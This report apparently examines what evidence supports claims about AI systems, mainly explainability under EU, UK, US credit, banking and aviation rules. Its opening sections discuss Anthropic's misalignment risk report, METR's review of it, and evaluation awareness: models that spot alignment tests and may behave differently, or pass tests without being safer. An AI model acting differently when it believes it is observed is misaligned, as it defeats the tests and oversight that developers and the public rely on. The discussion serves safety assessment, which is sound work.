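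Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like an assurance case. Its section on misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, has eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training of the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Other claims, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm, depend partly on monitoring how staff and agents use the models inside the company.

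The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find errors that people can confirm, but it carries little weight as independent evidence that Claude is safe.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

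METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. This matters for the next model because an argument based on limited capability weakens as models improve.

The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic had withheld from the public version examples that made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, partly because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety.

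Better access won't help if nobody knows what would count as sufficient evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to pass the tests.

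### When a model detects that it is being tested

A test result is evidence about real use only if the model would behave similarly there. Language models can detect signs of a test, such as an unrealistic file or an implausible opportunity to misbehave, and respond differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness is now common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more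 common than the company believes.

If a model did nothing wrong in 1,000 tests, and those tests were a random sample of real use, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3%. If the reasoning in 960 of those tests included discussion of whether the situation was a test, and the reviewer counted only the other 40, the limit would rise to about 7.5%.

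That calculation may exclude some valid tests, because a model can raise the possibility of a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Some of the remaining 40 tests may also have been affected, since the cue experiments show that something can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Evidence of explainability can also be affected by evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. A sentence about unauthorised access to an answer key looks a lot like a test, and a model that recognises this might ignore the cue, or mention it more readily than it would mention a shortcut in real use. The developer could use more natural cues, such as a colleague's mistaken note in a patient's file. It could also look for features that are active when the reasoning mentions a test, suppress them, and see whether the faithfulness rate changes. Checking samples of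 real use avoids the artificial setting, but the developer then again doesn't know the true cause of each answer.

### Giving users reasons they can check

For some purposes, a user doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. A nurse who asks about a drug dose mainly needs to know whether the dose is right. If the model cites the hospital's guideline, the nurse can open it and check that it is current and gives that dose for this kind of patient. The citation is useful even if the model found it after reaching its answer.

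Such a claim needs different evidence from a faithfulness test. The developer would check a sample of answers for sources that don't exist, sources that don't support the statement, and contrary guidance that the model left out. It would also have to test whether nurses open the sources. In Anthropic's cancer question, a good medical reference would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not that a cue had led the model to it.

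Checkable reasons give much less protection when several answers are defensible. Two patients might each have a good case for going first. The model could choose one because of the ambulance service listed in the record, but cite that patient's low oxygen, along with an accurate reading and a correct guideline. A nurse who checked the reading and the guideline would find nothing wrong. To support a claim that patients learn why the model ranked them as it did, the developer would still need evidence about the computation, such as the result of running the model again with a different ambulance service in the record.

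## What European and UK law asks for as proof

A patient who wants to know why the model put other people first may have a legal right to an answer. In the European Union, that right could come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, or from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. The UK has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act.

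Most of the AI Act's requirements for evidence apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already regulate. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it would cover the triage model in an emergency department. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, here the hospital, the "deployer".

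| Part of the Act | Who owes it to whom | What the Act names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developer to hospital | Instructions for use, with a list of contents | How transparent is "sufficiently" transparent |
| Article 14 | Developer and hospital to the staff who oversee the system | What those staff must be able to do | How often they must succeed |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Developer to authorities and outside assessors | Technical documentation, including test reports | Which tests, and what result is a pass |
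| Article 12 | Developer builds the logging, and both parties keep the logs they control | Automatic records of events | Which events someone would need to explain a decision |
| Article 86 | Hospital to patient | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | How much detail, and whether the patient has to understand it |

### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous and the measures for human oversight.

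The article is much more specific about accuracy than about explanations. Developers must say which metrics they used to test accuracy and what level the hospital can expect. For explanations, they must describe the system's ability to provide relevant information, but only "where applicable". They don't have to report fidelity, so a developer could tell the hospital that a SHAP plot appears beside every score without saying how often the plots are wrong. But the instructions must be "complete" and "correct", so a hospital could object if the developer left out a high error rate it knew about.

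"Sufficiently" causes the same difficulty here as in Ward and Habli's pattern, but the Act at least specifies the purpose of the transparency. A study of whether nurses interpret the score correctly and act on it sensibly would be direct evidence. The Act doesn't require such a study or set the share of nurses who would have to succeed.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. The article's wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

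Those abilities can conflict. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who had explanations gave up far more of their own correct answers than people who had only the AI's advice. A dashboard of explanations meant to help nurses interpret the score might make them more likely to follow a bad score. A warning in the training slides might be enough to document that nurses are aware of over-reliance, but this awareness is weak evidence that they will resist it.

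### Technical documentation and logs

Article 11 comes closest to asking for an assurance case. Developers must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance, before they put the system on the market. Annex IV lists the contents. Several of them bear on explainability:

- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- any trade-offs the developer made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements
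- an assessment of the technical measures that hospitals need to interpret the output
- the tests the developer ran, the metrics it used, and signed and dated test reports

The entry on trade-offs seems a natural place to record why the developer chose an opaque model over a readable one and how much accuracy that choice gained.

The entry on tests may be the most useful to a reviewer. It covers metrics for accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in the same part of the Act, which includes Article 13. A developer who measured transparency would therefore have to report the metrics used. The annex also requires "all test reports". Read literally, this would stop a developer from submitting only the best of three user studies. But the annex doesn't require any user study, so a developer could avoid having to disclose bad results by never testing the explanations.

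The annex requires developers to describe the solutions they adopted where no official European standards apply. An assurance case would fit well there, but so would a list of features, because the annex doesn't require an argument. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. The Act doesn't list explaining individual decisions as a purpose, and it sets minimum contents for the logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. A patient who complains after eight months might find that the record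 of the score no longer exists.

### Explanations for the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, other than a critical infrastructure system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision, so it could cover a nurse's decision based on an AI triage score.

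The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For a triage patient, the hospital might say that the model suggested an urgency score, that a nurse reviewed it, and that normal oxygen and heart rate were the main reasons for the low priority. The article doesn't specify how the hospital should establish that those were the reasons.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, reads the article much more broadly. It argues that an explanation must let people recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, because otherwise their separate right to complain to a regulator is of little use. One example is a calculation error that causes a medical examination to happen too late.

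If BEUC is right, hospitals would need to give patients process-based evidence about data and validation as well as an outcome-based explanation. Article 86 doesn't mention data or validation. BEUC's better argument is that the EU's highest court has interpreted a similar right under the GDPR according to its purpose, and might do the same here. Even so, few patients could tell from a hospital's letter whether a training dataset was biased. A regulator with access to the technical documentation could check this much more easily.

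BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86, including a duty to give reasons when refusing an explanation. The amended Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on many other articles, including 13 and 14, but doesn't name Article 86.

### The postponed timetable

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and Council, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. It postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 11 to 14, to these dates:

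- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I

The legislators' reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. A triage model can both have a listed use and be a medical device. The amending law doesn't specify which date applies to such a system, so its developer should plan for the earlier one.

It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article sits in a different chapter of the Act, and the amending law did not change that chapter's starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, while a patient could answer that the article only requires the system to be listed in Annex III.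 No court seems to have decided this.

If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change. The exemption gives developers some reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigns, which could leave hospitals with explanations that nobody has had to document.

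### Who checks the evidence

For most Annex III systems, the developer checks its own evidence. It reviews its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and can then sell it. Some systems need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
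|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The developer, if it has fully applied official standards, or otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Annex I laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

Under the amending law, a system that falls under both annexes follows the procedure for the product. Triage software that counts as a medical device could therefore need an outside assessment, while a hiring system with equally poor explanations would not. Notified bodies already approved under the product laws can also assess AI systems under certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

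The EU's AI Office will be responsible for outside assessments of some other systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will have notified bodies carry them out. The Office can also order companies it supervises to explain their systems and give it access to them.

Self-assessment leaves the choice of evidence almost entirely to the developer. The authorities can demand the documentation later, but the first independent person to examine the explanations may be a nurse using the system. A hospital that wants an earlier check will have to ask for one before buying it.

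### What the GDPR requires: the Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system makes a decision about them without real human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The controller, the organisation responsible for the data, must provide this information. The GDPR has no list of technical documents like the one in Annex IV.

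Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score contradicted the assessment, because it indicated very good credit.

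An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, ruled that the company had already done enough. CK went back to court, where a court-appointed expert said she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

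The CJEU ruled that the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result, even if the system is complicated. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and it must let the person understand which of their data the system used.

Disclosing the algorithm isn't enough, because most people would not understand a complex formula. A detailed account of every step isn't enough either. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons for it. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

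That is close to a counterfactual explanation. A regulator can check one fairly easily by changing the data as described and running the model again. The check wouldn't show that the controller had picked the most relevant counterfactual, though. A lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed with £10,000 more income and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough.

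The words "actually applied" amount to a fidelity requirement, since an explanation of a procedure the company didn't use would fail even if it were readable. The Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the real assessment produced its result if, as the Austrian court suspected, that result differed from the score given to CK. But the Court set no test of fidelity and didn't adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, so the person who receives an explanation may have no way to verify it.

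### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

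This arrangement gives developers a legal reason to prepare the two versions that the ICO recommends, with the formula, the comparison scores and the fidelity results in the fuller one. It also partly solves the verification problem, because an authority with the formula can check whether the explanation given to the patient is true. But that helps only if a dispute reaches the authority. CK's dispute, over a contract worth €120 a year, took more than five years to get from the first court decision to the CJEU's ruling.

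### Later law and the question of human involvement

In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post on the right to explanation, describes the test as whether the lender gives the score a determining role.

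The same reasoning could affect the triage model. If nurses weigh the score against their own judgement, the hospital can say that a person makes the decision, and the GDPR right to information about the logic may not apply. If they almost always follow the score, it might count as the decision. A user study of how often nurses overrule the model would be evidence about which law applies and whether the explanation works.

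The revised Consumer Credit Directive contains a newer right. Under Article 18(8), which has applied since 20 November 2026, a borrower can get a clear explanation of their creditworthiness assessment if it involved automated processing of personal data, even if that processing wasn't the sole basis for the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks involved and their effect on the decision. The borrower can also ask for human intervention and a review.

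Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published a similar argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. But Article 86 is displaced only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right. It could still matter when a person, such as a nurse, makes the final decision with AI advice, because the GDPR right may not apply there and the credit directive certainly doesn't.

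### The position in the UK

British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. UK data protection law still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK rules on significant decisions made entirely by automated systems. The old Article 22 banned them with a few exceptions. The new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, generally allow them if the organisation gives people information about the decision and lets them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so they would apply to a fully automated triage system.

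A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, an organisation has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't say what evidence would show that human involvement was meaningful. Evidence that nurses have enough time and information to disagree with the score, and sometimes do, would be better than a nurse's name in the log, which would show only that somebody clicked a button.

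The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions was never a statutory code, so organisations don't break the law just by departing from it. The duty to give people information about automated decisions doesn't depend on the guidance. Until the ICO finishes its review, a developer can still use the guidance to organise an assurance case but should check its legal statements against current law.

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there, so a British developer that wants to sell the triage model in Dublin as well as London will need the Annex IV documentation.

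### Criticism of technical explanations

Several researchers doubt that methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals can do what these laws require. Their criticisms concern different steps in getting from a true explanation to a successful complaint.

Górski argues that technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but tells people nothing useful. For example, a loan applicant might learn from an attribution that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal. Even if that describes the model accurately, the applicant still wouldn't know whether the lender was entitled to count age against them. Górski distinguishes how a decision came about from how someone can justify it, and thinks a right to explanation should cover both. The Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, requires lenders to base assessments on relevant information about the consumer's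 finances, so a justification would have to connect the reasons for the refusal to that rule.

Justifications are easier to invent than attributions. A lender could reject someone because of their age and then find a lawful reason in their bank statements. So it matters that Górski wants a justification in addition to a technical explanation, and that the CJEU requires an account of what the controller actually did. A regulator should ask for evidence that the lawful reason is also the real one, for example by rerunning the model with the applicant's age changed.

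*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that an explanation can suggest a model makes errors without showing that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a LIME explanation shows that, for applicants like Maria, a higher income reduces the chance of a loan. This looks absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some applicants with similar details, but Maria might really be unable to repay. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so errors about similar applicants are only a very weak reason to overturn the decision about her. People's intuitions about what looks absurd can also be mistaken.

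This is a strong objection to treating a LIME plot as proof that a decision was wrong. But a person who asks for human review under the GDPR doesn't have to prove the decision wrong first. An absurd explanation could be reason enough for someone at the bank to look at Maria's file, and if many applicants received similar explanations, a regulator would have good reason to examine the model.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, instead of receiving one that the company has chosen. An applicant who suspects that her postcode mattered could change it and see whether the decision changes. This would reduce the company's power to select a flattering explanation, although applicants would have to guess which inputs to try.

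*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares the requirements of several areas of European law. It concludes that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness and confidence estimates. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 review by three researchers, two of whom led the 2024 study, found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that most research on explanation methods focuses on technical metrics rather than compliance.

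Part of the problem may be mathematical. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) requires at minimum that an explanation reveal something about the model that the prediction alone doesn't. Local explanations can fail this requirement for arbitrarily complex models, but they can meet it if the model is simple or well-behaved enough, as SHAP does for shallow decision trees. A developer who relies on SHAP to meet a legal duty therefore needs evidence about the model as well as the method. Measuring fidelity on real patients would be more direct than proving that the model is simple.

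*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment. It ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those the Act's requirements call for. The ranking could help a developer rule out an unsuitable method early, but it can't show that a particular system complies, because a method's fidelity varies between models and a high-ranking method may still produce plots that nurses misread.

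Technical explanations can still be useful legal evidence despite these criticisms. A counterfactual that the developer has verified is good evidence of what the model would have done with different data. But it doesn't prove that the patient can contest the decision, which depends on whether they understand the explanation, whether it shows them anything worth contesting, and whether anyone will consider their objection.

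### Who holds the evidence

Even a hospital that wants to give a full explanation may not have the evidence. Suppose the triage developer has built its product on a language model that another company owns and runs on its own servers. When a patient asks the hospital for an explanation, the hospital asks the developer and the developer asks the model company, but each may hold only part of the answer.

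*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) reports that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings or the thresholds applied afterwards. The model's provider may also update or replace the model. If a hospital tested the system in spring and used it to score a patient in autumn, nobody may be able to tell which version produced the score.

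Besides the missing records, the triage developer lacked the model's weights. The developer could prompt the model to explain its outputs and test it with planted cues, but couldn't inspect the model's internals to check whether those explanations were complete.

Article 86 of the AI Act puts the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, which is usually the party that knows least about the model. A hospital that deploys a scoring system, for example, receives instructions for use under Article 13, but these describe the system in general. The Act gives the hospital no explicit right to evidence about an individual patient's score. The CJEU avoided some of this difficulty in *Dun & Bradstreet* because CK sought the explanation from the company that calculated her score, not from the phone operator that used it.

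The amending law strengthens the duties further up the chain. A developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open. If somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must also:

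- share enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail
- provide targeted access for testing

Companies that break these rules can now face fines.

The original company's duties don't apply if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the maker of a general-purpose chatbot put this in its terms, a developer who built a triage tool on the chatbot anyway would have no right to the documents under that rule. The new duties are also in the part of the Act postponed until December 2027 or later. Makers of general-purpose models already have to give developers some documentation about capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't cover individual decisions.

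For now, the hospital's best protection is its contract with the developer. The contract could require the developer to record the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and thresholds used for every score, keep those records for as long as patients can complain, and give notice before any update. The developer would need matching terms from the model company, including continued access to old versions.

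The hospital can then test whether the arrangement works before a patient asks. Each month, it could pick 100 past scores at random and ask the developer to reproduce them from the records. If only 70 matched, the hospital would know it could not reliably explain the others. Some language models give slightly different answers to the same input, so the parties should agree beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Even after a successful rerun, the hospital would need a fidelity test to check whether the stated reasons were right.

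## What finance, aviation and medical-device regulators ask for

Lenders, aircraft makers and medical-device companies must also satisfy their own industries' regulators, whose requirements are often more specific than the AI Act's. The table compares these requirements by audience.

| Audience | What the company must show | Named artefact | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused borrowers in the US | The main reasons for the refusal | A notice to the applicant | Examiners and courts, after the lender sends it |
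| Bank managers and supervisors | That the bank understands the model well enough for its use | Model documentation and validation reports | Independent staff in the bank, then supervisors |
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | That they can use the explanation in the time they have | No particular study or format | The aviation authority, before approval |
| Aviation engineers and investigators | That they can work out what the system did | Recorded operating data | The aviation authority, before approval |
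| Medical staff and patients | What the device does, how well it works and, when available, how it reaches results | None, though the US regulator suggests a model card | The device regulator or an outside assessor, usually before sale |

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Regulation B, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires lenders that reject an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders can't just cite their internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low.

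Suppose a model refuses a car loan mainly because the applicant paid two bills late and had used nearly all of her available credit.

| Reason in the notice | Adequate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score." | No | Regulation B rules this reason out |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." | No | Her income was not why the model refused the loan |
| "Two late payments in the past year. Balances close to your credit limits." | Yes | The reasons are specific and match what the model used |

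The second notice would fail even though its wording resembles a reason on the regulator's sample form. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In the circular's example, a lender whose model refuses someone because of their profession can't tell them that their projected income is too low, even if it believes the two are related. This is a fidelity requirement, much like the CJEU's demand for an account of the procedure "actually applied".

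The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule says that listing more than four reasons in the notice is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. The CJEU has suggested explaining European credit scores by stating how different data would have changed the result, which would give an applicant more information.

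The interpretation also describes two ways to pick the main reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the biggest shortfalls become the reasons. With the invented numbers below, the two methods give different notices.

| Factor | Shortfall against people who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
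|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 25 | 20 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 15 | 27 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 4 |
| Recent applications for credit | 4 | 12 |

A lender that gives three reasons would mention the applicant's job under the first method and her recent applications under the second. Both notices would be accurate, but only the second would prompt her to wait a few months before applying again. A lender that uses SHAP on a more complex model has a similar choice, because the contributions depend on which applicants it compares her with. The reasons can also change when the lender retrains the model, as Caraker and colleagues found with correlated inputs. The lender should therefore check them after every update.

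Nobody has to check a notice before the lender sends it. Examiners may review a sample later, and borrowers can sue, but a borrower who gets a plausible false reason has little cause to suspect it. An examiner could catch some false reasons by improving the stated factors in the applicant's record and rerunning the model. If the score barely changed, the lender would have to explain why it gave those reasons.

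### The withdrawn US circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to complex algorithms and took the position that a lender can't use a model whose complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's website now marks the 2023 circular, which contains the profession example, as archived.

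These changes leave in place the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from Regulation B and the law behind it. Neither makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the documents under a general policy against issuing guidance, without disputing their content. But lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit view of how the duty applies to hard-to-explain models, so they and examiners have more room to disagree about, for example, whether a SHAP ranking is accurate enough.

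### Bank models and their supervisors

Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether a bank depends on a model it doesn't understand than with any one applicant. They expect banks to practise model risk management, meaning internal controls on who approves a model, how its developers document it, who checks it independently and how the bank monitors it in use.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance of this kind from five countries. Most of the guidance doesn't mention explainability, but it requires some in practice, because a bank can hardly document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without understanding the model to some extent.

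When the paper came out in September 2025, the main US guidance was a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under that guidance, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs don't make sense. A 2021 handbook for OCC examiners addressed explainability more directly, saying that a bank should determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model's level of explainability is appropriate for its use. A bank could meet that expectation with very different evidence for a marketing model and a lending model.

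Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued the final version of its Guideline E-23 the same month. It explicitly covers AI and applies to banks and insurers from May 2027. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk and match the depth of review to the rating. The 2023 draft also expected a model's validators, who must be independent of its developers, to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) says firms have under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions. "Prove" suggests a clear standard of proof, which an expectation that stakeholders understand a model doesn't provide. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute have suggested deciding how much explanation is enough by considering what needs explaining,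 who the audience is, how much the decision matters and how complex the model is.

Guidance differs most on models that a bank buys from someone else. The 2011 US guidance accepts that the bank may not see inside such a model and may have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and observing how the outputs change. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, that would rule out most products built on a commercial language model. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, half the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models.

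### Models that resist explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the guidance ironically calls for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors expect more scrutiny of riskier models, and a lack of explainability is one of the things that makes a model risky.

Their first suggestion is that a bank should have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model does only slightly better, the bank should use the simpler one. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", they would let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard, provided that the model falls only a little short of it and the bank adds safeguards. These could include:

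- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent outputs
- closer monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions

Complex models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold are harder to accommodate, because a bank profits if its model underestimates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing them only for some types of lending, or setting a stricter output floor. The floor in the current international rules prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. A higher floor, such as 85%, would limit the damage from a wrong model without anyone having to understand why it was wrong.

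This is a sensible way to contain risk, but supervisors would struggle to judge whether a model falls only a little short because, according to the paper, there are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. The safeguards also address different problems. A consistency test would catch a model that gives the same borrower two different scores, but not one that always underrates the risk of a certain type of loan.

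The case for waivers also depends on complex models performing better, but the paper cites OSFI and the Global Risk Institute for the view that they don't always. That is a good reason to require the comparison with simpler models before discussing a waiver.

### Aviation: engineers and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. Its first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for trustworthy AI, and a second will apply them to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the first proposal. The agency has also published a series of concept papers that describe in more detail what it will expect from applicants. The latest is a draft from June 2026.

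The EASA concept paper of 2024, which the new draft builds on, divides explainability by audience. One set of objectives concerns everyone except the end user, mainly the engineers who develop and certify a system and the investigators who examine it after something goes wrong. The applicant should:

- identify these people and what each of them needs explained
- choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs
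- have the system monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the limits set for it
- record the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how the crew or controllers interacted with it

The paper pairs many of its objectives with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's early view of how an applicant could meet them. For the last objective, it distinguishes between recordings for routine safety monitoring and for accident investigation. An airline looking for gradual deterioration needs data from thousands of uneventful flights, while an investigator needs the exact sequence of events on a single flight.

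Suppose an AI assistant suggests that an air traffic controller turn one aircraft away from another, and the two nearly collide. An investigator would need the radar data the assistant received, the version of the model, the suggestion, what appeared on the screen and when the controller responded. With these, the investigator could rerun the model and change one input at a time to find out what led to the suggestion. Any explanation of the suggestion would have to be tested against this record, although the record alone doesn't explain it.

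### Aviation: pilots and controllers

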